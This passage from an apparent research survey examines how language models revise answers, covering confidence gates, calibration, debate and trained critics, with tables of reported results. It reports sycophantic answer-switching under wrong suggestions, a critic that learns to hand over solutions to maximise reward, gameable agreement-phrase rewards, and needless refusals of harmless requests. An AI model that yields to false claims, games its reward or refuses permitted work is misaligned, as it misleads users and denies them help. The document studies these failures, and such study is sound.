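For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rewarding every step made the verdicts more accurate overall than rewarding only the final answer, but it didn't improve the final answers. For Llama-3.1-8B, it made final answers about two points worse. The final-answer reward was better at teaching Qwen2.5-Math-7B to catch its wrong answers, which most need catching. The step-by-step reward also scored the intermediate attempts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding verdicts. In PAG, the verdict gave a small benefit, roughly 0.7 points for the smallest model.

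PAG's figures suggest why better verdicts add so little. For every 1,000 MATH500 problems, the trained 1.5B model would get about 378 wrong at first and correctly reject about 249 of those answers. It would also reject about 55 right answers. Its accuracy rose by three points after revision, or 30 problems, so it must have corrected between about 30 and 85 of the 249 errors it had detected, depending on how many of the 55 right answers it made wrong. It therefore left at least 65% of its detected errors uncorrected, and the main obstacle was finding the right answer.

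A verdict on the revision could recover some of the right answers that the model spoils by revising. In PAG's usual two-attempt setting, the second answer replaces the first without a check. Comparing the two could save at most the 55 right answers that the model wrongly rejected, or 5.5 points, and less if some of the revisions were still right. PAG's checks can help choose between answers. When the trained models wrote many answers to each problem, picking the one they rated most likely to be correct beat picking the most common answer by about 1 point on MATH500 and 1.5 on AIME 2024.

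## Revising only when the first answer is uncertain

A verdict labels an answer right or wrong, but a model's confidence in an answer varies by degree. A gate is a rule for deciding whether to revise each answer. The simplest gate allows revision only when the model that wrote the answer has low confidence in it.

### When a revision is worth making

Ideally, an author would revise whenever the revised answer is more likely to be right than the first one. The formula for final accuracy, with its keep rate K and fix rate F, also works for a single answer if p, the chance that the first answer is right, replaces the starting accuracy:

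chance that the revision is right = pK + (1 − p)F

If a first answer has probability p of being right, and revision keeps a right answer right with probability K and fixes a wrong one with probability F, then revising raises the chance of a right answer when p is below F/(1 − K + F). With K = 0.9 and F = 0.3, the cut-off is 0.75. Revising an answer that is 95% likely to be right lowers its chances to 87%, while revising one that is 40% likely to be right raises them to 54%.

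Suppose this author answers 100 questions and is confident about 80 of them.

| First answers | Right | Wrong | Spoiled if revised | Repaired if revised | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 confident | 76 | 4 | 7.6 | 1.2 | −6.4 |
| 20 unsure | 8 | 12 | 0.8 | 3.6 | +2.8 |
| All 100 | 84 | 16 | 8.4 | 4.8 | −3.6 |

Revising every answer lowers accuracy from 84% to 80.4%. Revising only the low-confidence answers raises it to 86.8%. Revising only the wrong answers would raise it to 88.8%, so selecting answers by confidence gains 2.8 of the 4.8 points available.

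In this example, confidence in the first answer is enough for deciding which answers to revise, but only because every answer has the same K and F. As Zhang points out, spotting a wrong answer and predicting whether a revision will help are different tasks. The author may be unsure because the questions are too hard for it, and then a second attempt will probably fail too. If F were only 0.05 for the unsure answers, revising them would repair 0.6 answers and spoil 0.8 on average.

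### Confident mistakes

Whether the gate helps also depends on how the mistakes are split between the confident and unsure groups. Suppose there are still 84 right answers and 16 wrong ones, but eight of the mistakes move into the confident group. That group now has 68 right answers and 12 wrong ones, and the unsure group has 16 right and 4 wrong. The accuracy of the unsure answers is 0.80, which is above the cut-off of 0.75. Revising them spoils 1.6 right answers and repairs 1.2 wrong ones, so the gate lowers accuracy by 0.4 points compared with revising nothing.

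Confident mistakes matter even more when there is an outside critic. A gate based only on confidence in the first answer treats valid and invalid critiques alike. If the author is confident that 180 pens are left, the gate blocks the revision even when a critic correctly points out the missing subtraction. A better gate would estimate how likely the revised answer is to be right given the critique, but making that estimate is most of the work of evaluating the critique. The two main studies of gates avoid this problem by covering only intrinsic self-correction.

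### Gates for 29 models

Zhang trained gates for many of the 82 combinations of model and task in the survey of 29 open models. Each gate is a small statistical model, such as a logistic regression, used to decide whether to request a revision. Its only inputs are the first answer and information about how the language model produced it, including word probabilities, the length of the reply and whether the answer was in the required format.

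Two identities show what a gate contributes, where N is the number of questions:

gain over never revising = (repairs let through − losses let through)/N

gain over always revising = (losses blocked − repairs blocked)/N

In the worked example, the gate lets through 3.6 repairs and 0.8 losses, a gain of 2.8 points over never revising. It blocks 7.6 losses and 1.2 repairs, a gain of 6.4 points over always revising. Both comparisons are necessary because, if revision helps on almost every question, a gate can beat never revising and still do worse than always revising.

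The table gives some of Zhang's results as percentages of questions answered correctly. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no reading questions, and Corr2Cause consists of questions about whether a set of correlations supports a causal claim.

| Model and task | Never revise | Always revise | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, BoolQ | 80.8 | 72.3 | 86.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4 | 43.0 | 43.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 66.6 | 77.8 | 71.3 |
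| Qwen3-Coder-30B, Corr2Cause | 56.1 | 83.7 | 56.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 10.2 | 3.9 | 9.6 |

The strongest evidence for gating comes from Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ. Revision was harmful without the gate but useful with it, producing 276 repairs and 106 losses. For Llama-3.1-8B, nearly all of the improvement came from revision itself. Based on the counts, its gate appears to have blocked about 20 losses and about 12 repairs, for a net gain of 0.6 points. With gating, Qwen3-Coder missed a gain of 27.6 points.

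The gate beat both never revising and revising everything in 19 of the 25 BoolQ settings with a gate, but in only 5 of 28 on GSM8K and 5 of 25 on Corr2Cause. Revising everything did the most damage on BoolQ, so a gate had more to prevent there. The median gain over never revising was only 0.5 points on BoolQ, 0.1 on GSM8K and 0.3 on Corr2Cause.

Zhang also had a selector choose one of the three policies for each setting, and the chosen policy did worse than the first answers in 10 of the 82 settings. These results may be too favourable, because Zhang could not confirm that every gate was tested on questions kept separate from its training data.

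### How well confidence has to sort answers

*The Calibration Floor* works out how good a confidence signal must be for a gate to pay. A gate sends some share of the wrong answers for revision, and some share of the right ones. It beats never revising when:

share of wrong answers sent / share of right answers sent > λ

λ = a(1 − K)/((1 − a)F)

Here a is the accuracy of the first answers, and K and F apply to the answers that the gate sends. If K and F are the same for all answers, λ is the losses from revising everything divided by the repairs, which is 8.4/4.8, or 1.75, in the worked example. The gate sends 75% of the wrong answers and 9.5% of the right ones, a ratio of 7.9, so the gate passes easily. After the eight mistakes move into the confident group, the ratio falls to 1.3 and the gate fails.

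Always revising sends every answer for revision, so its ratio is 1 and it helps only when λ is below 1. A gate beats always revising if it blocks more losses than repairs, which happens when the share of wrong answers left alone, divided by the share of right answers left alone, is below λ. The gate in the example meets this condition, with a ratio of 0.28. A gate is of little use when revision almost never spoils a right answer. If K were 0.99, λ would drop to 0.175, and always revising would gain 4.0 points to the gate's 3.5.

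The "calibration floor" is the weakest confidence signal that still allows a gain of at least one point. The paper scores a signal by how often it gives a right answer more confidence than a wrong one, when one of each is picked at random. Guessing would score 50%. The floor is about 75% for the worked example's K, F and starting accuracy, assuming bell-shaped confidence scores as in signal detection theory. A signal that scored 70% would allow a gain of at most about 0.6 points. The example's gain of 2.8 points assumes an unusually good signal, equivalent to a score of about 92%.

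### Repaired formatting that passes for correction

Before applying this test to real models, *The Calibration Floor* separates changes of answer from changes of format. A change in accuracy counts as content if the scoring program can read the author's answers both before and after revision, and as format if it can read only one of them. The table divides the effect of revision, in percentage points, between the two. TriviaQA is a set of trivia questions.

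| Model and task | Total change | From content | From format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B, MMLU | +8.0 | −2.3 | +10.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, MMLU | +14.5 | +0.7 | +13.8 |
| Gemma-4-12B, MMLU | +4.0 | 0.0 | +4.0 |
| Tencent Hy3, MMLU | +27.5 | 0.0 | +27.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, TriviaQA | +0.8 | +0.7 | 0.0 |

Revision seemed to raise the 2B model's MMLU score by eight points, but it lowered accuracy among answers that the program could read both before and after revision. Hy3, a much larger model, had the largest apparent gain but no net change in accuracy on such answers. The Hy3 result is less certain because the program couldn't read 49% of the model's first answers and the test covered only 153 questions.

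Formatting problems can also make revision appear to lower accuracy. With an earlier prompt, replies were often cut short, and revision lowered Qwen3.5-2B's accuracy on GSM8K by 21.3 points. A clearer prompt and more room for each reply reduced the loss to 1.7 points.

When a model's first answer is unreadable and its second is readable, the model may also have corrected a real mistake. To check, the researchers forced the models to end the reasoning they had already written with an answer in the right format. This removed a median of 71% of the gap between the total effect and the content effect across eight combinations with many unreadable answers. For Qwen3.5-9B on MMLU, the gain from revision fell from 14.5 to 5.3 points, still well above the 0.7 attributed to content. Some of the remaining gap may be real correction, or the forced ending may have prompted a new answer.

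Revision is a compute-heavy way to fix formatting problems. For Qwen3.5-4B on GSM8K, two rounds of revision recovered the right answer from 19.2% of the unreadable replies, while having the model complete the phrase "Therefore, my final answer is" recovered it from 63.5%.

Zhang's figures probably include some of the same effect. Llama-3.1-8B's low first score on GSM8K was already a reason to suspect this, and Qwen2.5-72B, a much larger model, got only 40.9% right on GSM8K before revision. Zhang tried simple gates that each used one kind of information. Compared with never revising, gates that used the format of the first answer gained a median of 0.6 points on GSM8K and 1.1 on Corr2Cause, while gates that used confidence gained 0.1 and zero. These comparisons cover different sets of models, but they suggest that some gates learned to detect badly formatted answers rather than uncertain ones.

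### Few cases where a gate pays

When format is set aside, *The Calibration Floor* finds that confidence gates can improve almost nothing in models of up to 12 billion parameters. The smallest models, with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters, changed between 4.5% and 19.9% of their readable answers, usually for the worse. A good gate could have prevented that damage, but the best confidence signals scored only 52% to 79%, and none of the six combinations of small model and task reached the one-point gain.

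The larger models' confidence, by contrast, was sometimes informative, but they so rarely changed a readable answer that perfect selection could have added at most 3.6 points, even by the most generous estimate.

Only one of the 25 combinations, Qwen3.5-9B on TriviaQA, met both conditions. Its best signal scored 76.7%, above the required 71.0%, but the researchers had picked that signal after comparing five. With a signal they had chosen in advance, the gate scored half a point higher than the better of the two simple policies and was not significantly better than revising the same number of answers at random.

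The model that wrote the answer can also decide whether to revise it. IoE prompting, a published method, instructs a model to keep its answer if it is confident and to update it otherwise. If the two answers differ, the model chooses between them in a further round. In the method's original test, GPT-3.5's reported accuracy on GSM8K rose from 74.9% to 78.5%. *The Calibration Floor* repeats the method with newer models and finds no gain. Qwen3.5-4B went from 81.8% to 81.5%, and Qwen3.5-9B from 89.5% to 88.2%. Part of the loss came from the method requiring the answer between double hash signs, which Qwen also uses for headings.

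### Rewarding reasoning that reduces uncertainty

All of these gates leave the model that writes the answers unchanged and only control when its revisions are used. Training can change how that model responds to its own uncertainty. ReVISE, for example, trains the model to produce a token that starts a revision. SMART, from Beigi and colleagues, uses uncertainty during training to find better reasoning for the model to learn from.

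The training starts from conversations in which a user challenges a correct answer or includes a false claim in the question. The model explores many possible replies in a branching search. At the start of each reasoning step, the search takes the most likely next tokens until their probabilities add up to more than 90%, and opens a branch for each. It therefore tries more alternatives where the model is less sure how to continue. For example, a single token with a probability of 95% produces one branch, while leading tokens with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 15% and 10% produce four.

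Each step earns a reward for reducing uncertainty about the answer:

step reward = entropy before the step − entropy after the step

Entropy measures uncertainty. It is zero when the model puts all its probability on one answer and 1 bit when the probability is split evenly between two. Suppose a step moves the model from an even split to 90% on one answer. Entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.47, so the step receives a reward of 0.53 before Beigi and colleagues rescale the rewards. Reasoning that ends in a right answer receives a further point. Reinforcement learning then makes the higher-scoring reasoning more likely.

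Beigi and colleagues intend the step reward to measure progress towards the correct answer, but this formula measures only certainty. A step that raised the model's confidence in a wrong answer to 90% would also earn 0.53. Only the point for the final answer distinguishes steps towards the correct answer from steps towards a wrong one, so that point is probably essential.

The table shows accuracy, as a percentage, on questions where the user challenged the model's answer.

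| Method | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no challenge | 55.6 | 51.9 | 57.8 |
| Untrained | 12.4 | 18.3 | 13.2 |
| GRPO | 36.6 | 30.8 | 45.2 |
| Tree search, final-answer reward only | 36.9 | 33.4 | 43.6 |
| Imitating the reasoning SMART found | 32.2 | 37.5 | 39.4 |
| SMART | 51.6 | 50.2 | 59.6 |

SMART recovered almost all the accuracy that models lost when challenged, and its models still accepted most valid corrections in a separate test. Qwen2.5 finished 1.8 points above its unchallenged accuracy, so some of the gain probably comes from better reasoning in general.

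Reinforcement learning on the reasoning that SMART had found scored 13 to 20 points higher than imitating that reasoning. Rewarding each step also seems to help, since both methods that rewarded only the final answer did worse. None of these comparisons separates the step rewards from the uncertainty-guided branching, so either could account for most of the improvement.

### Confidence that other models can use

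In SMART, the author's uncertainty stays inside its reasoning. In a debate, an author can also tell the others how confident it is, so they can give more weight to some answers than to others. Suppose 60% of the answers in a debate are right, and that right answers have an average confidence of 8 out of 10 and wrong ones 5. Weighting by confidence then raises the share of weight on right answers from 60% to (0.6 × 8)/(0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 5), or about 71%. Zhu and colleagues prove that debaters who weight answers this way move towards the right one on average, if confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

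Zhu and colleagues train models to state their confidence accurately. Each model gives a confidence from 0 to 10, which the training converts to a probability w. Leaving out scaling factors, the reward is log(w) if the answer is right and log(1 − w) if it is wrong. A model earns the highest average reward when w matches its actual chance of being right. For example, a model that is right 70% of the time averages −0.61 if it states 70% confidence and −0.76 if it states 90%.

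Zhu and colleagues chose training questions that the model answered correctly about half the time. On easy questions, the model was usually right with full confidence, which left few differences for GRPO to learn from. After training, Qwen2.5-7B gave right answers more confidence than wrong ones in 75.4% of pairs, up from 57.6%, and Llama-3.1-8B did so in 76.3%, up from 64.4%. Both rates are about the minimum needed for a one-point gain in the worked example. Measuring how often repeated samples agreed gave a stronger signal, at about 85%, but requires answering each question many times.

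Teaching the models to use one another's confidence was harder. When trained within debates, the models stopped discussing the other answers and gave only their own. To counter this, Zhu and colleagues added a reward for phrases such as "I agree" and "skeptical". A model can earn that reward by mentioning the other models without weighing what they wrote.

The trained debaters still did better than ordinary ones. Averaged over six question sets, Qwen2.5-7B scored 75.5% after confidence training, compared with 70.3% in an ordinary debate and 74.3% with a majority vote. Llama-3.1-8B scored 70.9%, compared with 66.7% in an ordinary debate and 68.5% with a vote. Debate after confidence training therefore beat voting by 1.2 points for Qwen and 2.4 points for Llama.

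Part of that comes from training to pick the best answer. Zhu and colleagues trained another version without the confidence reward and started both versions from a deliberately varied set of first answers. The confidence reward raised the average from 74.0% to 76.0% for Qwen and from 70.0% to 70.8% for Llama.

### What predicts a change of answer

Persuasion-Balanced Training has no explicit confidence score or gate, but the models it produces may have learned something similar. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues examined when their trained Llama-3.1-8B gave up its answer for the one its opponent proposed. They fitted a logistic regression to predict this from six features:

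- the probability the model gave its own answer
- the probability it gave the proposed answer
- how much the untrained model's answers varied over 20 samples
- how confident its own earlier message sounded
- how confident the opponent's message sounded
- whether the proposed answer was right

The regression predicted 96.4% of the decisions correctly. It still predicted 95.9% using only the two probabilities, and none of the other four features was statistically significant. The logarithms of the two probabilities had equal and opposite weights, so the prediction depends on the ratio between the probabilities. This ratio is the same "lead" that Yao and colleagues used to measure how firmly a model holds its answer.

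Comparing both answers is closer to the ideal rule than gating on the first answer alone. An author with low confidence in its answer will keep it if the alternative seems even worse, and a fairly confident author can still switch to a better one.

It is unclear from the main text of the paper whether the model was given only the question or also the conversation when it produced the two probabilities, so it is also unclear whether the model evaluates the critic's argument. If it was given only the question, the argument made almost no difference, and the model chose whichever answer it already gave a higher probability. If it was also given the conversation, a good argument could have raised the probability of the proposed answer. The result would then be less surprising, because the probability of an answer at the end of a conversation should predict which answer the model gives next.

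Stengel-Eskin and colleagues favour an explanation based on plausibility. For trivia, judging plausibility may be enough. An opponent who says that Jupiter has the shortest day offers little to check beyond the claim itself, and a model may recognise a right answer that it didn't produce. In the pens problem, 180 and 160 look equally plausible until someone does the subtraction. A direct test would keep both answers fixed and replace a sound argument with an unsound one. If the model accepted the opponent's answer equally often with either argument, it would be judging the answer and not the argument.

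### Yielding more when less certain

Many models without this training also change their answers more easily when they are unsure. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, measured this in seven models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4. They asked each multiple-choice question 100 times, or 50 times for GPT-5.4, to see whether the answer varied. They then asked a shorter version of the question, suggested a new option, which was always wrong, and had the model choose between that and its own answer. The table shows how often models switched.

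| Question set | All seven models, same answer every time | All seven models, answer varied | GPT-5.4, same answer every time | GPT-5.4, answer varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 29.0% | 39.6% | 16.6% | 18.1% |
| Medical treatment | 24.5% | 35.1% | 9.8% | 16.3% |
| Economics | 10.1% | 37.6% | 5.5% | 21.9% |
| Business | 16.2% | 29.9% | 13.9% | 29.9% |

Llama 3.3 70B showed the largest difference, switching answers on 7.0% of the economics questions it answered consistently and 77.2% of those it answered inconsistently. For a few models and question sets, uncertainty made almost no difference.

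Guo and colleagues call switching from a consistent answer "pure sycophancy" and attribute it to the training that makes models agreeable. They didn't test the models before that training, so their evidence doesn't establish this cause. A consistent answer also isn't necessarily a certain one. An option with a 1% chance of being chosen would be missing from 100 samples about 37% of the time.

Models also switched more often when the suggested answer was the wrong option they had previously been most likely to choose, which fits the idea that they compare the plausibility of the two answers. But attributing the same option to an attending physician or a panel of senior economists generally increased switching too, so plausibility alone can't explain their behavior.

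Yielding more when uncertain is reasonable, since an unsure author should also change its belief more under Bayes' rule. It may also do less harm than the switching rates suggest, because Guo and colleagues didn't separate right first answers from wrong ones, and switching from one wrong answer to another doesn't lower accuracy.

Most of the harm could come from confident answers because there are more of them. Suppose the author in the worked example received a wrong suggestion for every question and switched at the average rates for economics, whether or not its first answer was right. It would lose 7.7 of its 76 confident right answers and 3.0 of its 8 unsure right answers. A gate that protected confident answers would prevent the larger loss, but it would also block any valid critique of the four confident mistakes.

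## Training the author or training the critic

An author that guards against bad critiques will sometimes reject good ones. Training the critic avoids this trade-off in principle, because an author can safely follow a critic that is almost always right. One trained critic can also serve many authors, including commercial models that the critic's developer cannot retrain. It is unclear whether critics can get good enough to make the author's judgement unnecessary.

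### What false alarms cost

Suppose an author answers 100 questions and gets 90 right. A critic flags 80% of the wrong answers and only 10% of the right ones. Because there are so many more right answers, the critic flags nine of them and only eight wrong ones. An author that always changes a flagged answer will get those nine wrong and fix, say, half of the eight, so its accuracy falls from 90% to 85%.

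A more careful author rejects half of the false alarms, along with a tenth of the true ones. It loses 4.5 points and gains 3.6, so it does much better than the obedient author but slightly worse than if it had ignored the critic. The table varies the critic's false alarms and the share of errors the author can repair once it accepts a true alarm.

| Right answers flagged | Author | Errors repaired after a true alarm | Points lost | Points gained | Final accuracy |
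|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Obedient | 50% | 9.0 | 4.0 | 85.0% |
| 10% | Careful | 50% | 4.5 | 3.6 | 89.1% |
| 10% | Careful | 90% | 4.5 | 6.5 | 92.0% |
| 5% | Obedient | 50% | 4.5 | 4.0 | 89.5% |
| 5% | Careful | 50% | 2.25 | 3.6 | 91.35% |
| 0% | Obedient | 50% | 0 | 4.0 | 94.0% |
| 0% | Careful | 50% | 0 | 3.6 | 93.6% |

Halving the critic's false alarms helps slightly more than having the author reject half of them, because the author also rejects some true alarms. If the critic raised no false alarms, the author's best policy would be to accept every alarm. But with a repair rate of 50%, this policy breaks even only if at least two-thirds of the alarms are true, which here means the critic can flag at most 4.4% of right answers.

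The critic's target also gets harder to meet as authors improve. The original critic would raise the accuracy of an author that always follows its feedback from 70% to 75%. If that author started at 98%, the critic would have to flag fewer than 1% of right answers to raise accuracy at all.

### Rewarding a critic for the revision

Several methods train a critic while keeping the author frozen. The critic comments on an answer, the author revises it, and the critic receives a reward if the revision is good. Nobody has to label the critique as valid or invalid, but the reward has the same weakness as other outcome labels.

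*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to programming. In its method, CTRL, the critic first learns to imitate critiques written with access to test results. It then learns through reinforcement learning (GRPO) to write critiques without seeing those results, receiving a reward of 1 if the revised program passes every test and 0 otherwise. Both author and critic start as Qwen2.5-Coder, a programming model with 32 billion parameters, and only the critic is trained.

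The table shows the effect of one revision on two sets of problems, as percentages of all problems. Without a critique, the author solves 7.9% of CodeContests, a set of hard competition problems, and 77.8% of MBPP+, a set of basic ones.

| Critic | CodeContests fixed | CodeContests spoiled | CodeContests final | MBPP+ fixed | MBPP+ spoiled | MBPP+ final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen2.5-Coder | 2.3 | 1.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 77.8 |
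| GPT-4o | 4.9 | 2.1 | 10.7 | 3.8 | 4.2 | 77.5 |
| CTRL | 4.7 | 0.9 | 11.8 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 78.8 |

On CodeContests, 92% of the first programs are wrong, so there are few correct programs for false alarms to break. On MBPP+, which is closer to the worked example, GPT-4o's critiques fixed more programs than CTRL's but broke more than they fixed. CTRL had the better overall result because its critiques broke fewer programs.

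Reinforcement learning apparently improved the critic's advice more than its verdicts. The critic's score for judging programs right or wrong was 68.6 after the imitation stage and rose only to 69.1 after reinforcement learning, while the share of CodeContests problems where revision broke a correct program fell from 3.0% to 0.85%. Revised programs also resembled the originals less than when the untrained model criticised itself. Some of the benefit may come from getting the author to start again, but Xie and colleagues don't compare CTRL with a plain retry, which would test this.

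The CTRL critic also helped GPT-4o, an author it had never trained with, though on one benchmark an untrained critic helped more. On CodeContests, the CTRL critic raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 20.6% to 23.0%, compared with 21.0% when GPT-4o criticised itself. On LiveCodeBench, it raised accuracy from 32.3% to 33.4%, while the untrained critic raised it to 35.4%.

### When there is no test to pass

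Dialogue and summaries have no unit tests, so *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (Yu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) rewards the critic by how often a revision beats the first answer. The method, RCO, has the author model write five revisions after each critique. A larger model compares each revision with the first answer twice, swapping their order to cancel any bias towards one position. A win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and the average is the critique's "utility". Three wins, a tie and a loss would give 0.7. Training then makes the critic more likely to write high-utility critiques.

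With Llama-3-8B as the critic, this training raised average utility on new prompts from 75.8% to 84.3%. Revising without any critique scored 72.6%, so the untrained critic added only about three points and the trained critic nearly 12.

Yu and colleagues also trained the same critic on a judge's direct preferences between pairs of critiques. Its utility fell to 72.9%. Human evaluators preferred its comments to those of the two untrained critics in the comparison, but the resulting revisions were no better. A critique can evidently impress a reader without helping the author, which is a good reason to score the revision.

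Yu and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that RCO trains the critic to write more usable critiques but doesn't train the author to use them. Their accuracy results also don't show how many right answers the critiques spoiled. On GSM8K, for example, average accuracy across five authors rose from 42.1% initially to 71.0% after RCO's critiques, but this net gain combines wrong answers fixed with right answers spoiled.

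### A critic that works with new authors

CADDIE, which Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026) describe in *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, trains a critic to advise an author partway through a task. The main task is MuSiQue, a set of questions that require the author to search for several facts and combine them. The training works as follows:

1. A frozen Qwen3-4B author starts searching.
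2. At a randomly chosen step, the critic writes 16 alternative pieces of advice.
3. The author continues from the same point after each one.
4. Advice that leads to a right final answer earns 1, and other well-formed advice earns 0.
5. Training makes the successful advice more likely and the rest less likely.

After training, the author decides when to ask for advice, up to three times per question. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly when the author searches a supplied set of 20 passages. The critic trained only with Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model than Kimi K3.

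| Author | No critic | Untrained Qwen3-4B critic | Untrained Kimi K3 critic | CADDIE critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 21.6 | 23.3 | 29.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | 28.4 | 34.8 | 36.0 | 41.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 46.6 | 45.3 | 41.1 | 55.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 38.6 | 34.4 | 30.2 | 51.0 |

This is good evidence that one critic can serve many authors. The untrained Qwen3-4B critic is also a useful control because it is the same model under the same rules, so extra turns alone can't explain CADDIE's advantage over it.

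The transfer has limits. When the author models searched Wikipedia instead, a critic trained for that setting added 6.2 points for Kimi K3 but only 0.8 for each of the other two new authors. Polezhaev and colleagues also tried both critics on web research and customer service, with two authors. The Wikipedia-trained critic raised average success in all six combinations of author and task. The other critic raised it in five but lowered Qwen3.8-27B's success at web research from 48.8% to 44.5%.

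The results with untrained critics show why the author's judgement still matters. These critics lowered the accuracy of both Qwen3.8-27B and Kimi K3, and Kimi K3 lost more than eight points when it acted as its own critic. Both authors evidently acted on bad advice despite instructions to check any advice against the passages they found.

CADDIE also relies on an untrained author to judge when to request advice. In a separate test on Wikipedia, Qwen3.8-27B scored 19.1% when it could choose when to request a single piece of advice, and 25.9% when the same critic always gave its advice at the fourth step.

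### Critics that take over the task

Rewarding only the revision can also teach a critic to do the author's work. In the pens problem, a hint to check the subtraction leaves the author some chance of failing. A critique that works out the answer as 160 leaves almost none if the author copies it, so it earns more reward. When Polezhaev and colleagues tried CADDIE on step-by-step maths, they found that within a few hundred training steps the critic was increasingly supplying solutions for the author to follow.

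If the author always copies, the pair is only as accurate as the critic, and a weak critic will make a strong author less accurate. Polezhaev and colleagues recommend CADDIE for tasks the critic can't complete alone, such as those that need further searches. An author that checked solutions before copying them would also weaken the critic's incentive to write bad ones, though a correct solution would still bring the critic the highest reward.

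### How much depends on the author

Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, tested 13 open models with 1 to 120 billion parameters, none of them trained for the experiment. Each model served as author with each of the 13 models, including itself, as critic, which gives 169 pairs per task. A program checked each answer. If the answer was wrong, the critic gave feedback without seeing the solution, and the author tried again, up to ten attempts in all.

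The table gives the average percentage of problems solved within ten attempts. The last two columns show how much of the variation in improvement between author-critic pairs is predictable from the author alone or the critic alone.

| Task | Plain retries | Author's own feedback | Best critic for each author | Variation explained by author | Variation explained by critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
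| Omni-MATH (olympiad maths) | 43.9 | 48.6 | 60.5 | 86% | 9% |
| Codeforces (programming) | 52.8 | 57.0 | 68.7 | 83% | 10% |
| Linguini (language puzzles) | 12.0 | 12.6 | 21.6 | 80% | 13% |
| ARC-AGI1 (grid puzzles) | 18.2 | 26.9 | 33.2 | 96% | 1% |

Cupiał and colleagues conclude that improvement depends more on the author's ability to use feedback than on who gives it. The percentages alone don't quite establish this, because they include all improvement since the first attempt, and authors also differ in how much they gain from plain retries (from 7 to 50 points on Omni-MATH).

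Subtracting the plain-retry results gives a better measure. On Omni-MATH, the best critic then adds 1.9 points for GPT-OSS-120B and 33.6 for Qwen3.5-9B. The difference between authors is still large, partly because GPT-OSS-120B already solved 68% of the problems by retrying and had less left to gain.

The choice of critic also matters, since the best and worst critics for the same author differed by 9 to 16 points on average. The results give some support for using one critic with many authors, because Gemma4-26B was the best critic for 10 of the 13 authors on Omni-MATH. This was surprising, since only about 24% of its own first answers were right. But a smaller model in its family scored around 45%, so some of Gemma4-26B's low score may come from badly formatted or unfinished answers.

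In this experiment, the author receives feedback only after a wrong answer, so it never has to defend a right one. The "ability to use feedback" here means the ability to repair errors, which is only one part of evaluating a critique. The worked example suggests that this part is important, because raising the careful author's repair rate from 50% to 90% improved its accuracy more than halving the critic's false alarms did.

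### Correct critiques that change nothing

*Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing whether an author can simply rely on a precise critic. The study gave 4,181 Omni-MATH problems to teams whose members were all the same model, gpt-oss-120b. In the pipeline design, a planner breaks down the problem, an executor writes an answer and a reviewer criticises it. In the discussion design, three equal members share one draft answer that all three must approve.

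| Measure | Pipeline | Discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings that identified a real error | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Correct critiques after which the answer changed | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Right answers kept after a false warning | 92% | 71% |
| Final accuracy | 85.2% | 89.2% |

The pipeline had the more precise reviewer but the lower final accuracy. Of every 100 warnings, the pipeline would act on roughly 29 true ones and one false one, while the discussion would act on 60 true ones and 10 false ones. Treating these changes as accepted critiques gives a d′ of about 1.0 for the pipeline and 2.1 for the discussion, so excessive caution was not the pipeline's only problem.

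The two designs differ in more than their authors. In the discussion, the member that notices an error can help correct the shared draft, while the pipeline's reviewer has to persuade another member. The discussion also generated about 50% more text. Yang and colleagues present their results as evidence about the whole designs and don't claim that any single difference explains the gap.

They then changed how the pipeline delivered its critiques. Requiring the executor to acknowledge each critique made the results worse. Final accuracy fell to 82.5%, and only 17.5% of correct critiques led to a change. The executor could acknowledge a critique without changing its answer, much as a model trained to judge feedback can fail to follow its own verdict when it revises.

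Putting the critique directly into the executor's working context raised accuracy to 86.3%, even though only 22.7% of correct critiques led to a change, a smaller share than in the original pipeline. Acting on more correct critiques therefore can't be the only way to improve answers. A smaller test with Gemma 3 27B showed the same split between precision and use of critiques, but the designs ranked differently overall.

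### Training both together

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained both the author and the critic in *The Alignment Waltz*. The task was to answer safely without refusing harmless requests. Their method, WaltzRL, starts with two copies of Llama-3.1-8B. The author gets a reward of 1 if another model judges its response to be both safe and not a needless refusal, and 0 otherwise.

The critic labels the author's response as unsafe, a needless refusal or acceptable. If it finds a problem, it gives feedback and the author responds again. The central part of the critic's reward is:

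improvement reward = author's reward after feedback − author's reward before feedback

Feedback scores 1 if it turns a bad response into a good one, 0 if it makes no difference, and −1 if it turns a good response into a bad one. Zhang and colleagues keep this score only if the critic's label was right, and otherwise set it to 0. Without this condition, the labels became less accurate during training.

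Training has two stages. In the first, the author stays frozen while the critic learns to label responses, with a separate reward for correct labels. In the second, both models train together without that reward. The table gives the average percentage of harmful prompts that produced an unsafe response and of harmless prompts that the model refused. The overall score combines the success rates on both kinds of prompt.

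| What was trained | Critic used in the test? | Unsafe | Refused | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | No | 26.5 | 25.7 | 73.9 |
| Neither | Yes | 13.4 | 12.7 | 86.9 |
| Author only | No | 12.2 | 8.6 | 89.6 |
| Critic only | Yes | 5.1 | 14.2 | 90.1 |
| Both | Yes | 3.7 | 7.6 | 94.3 |

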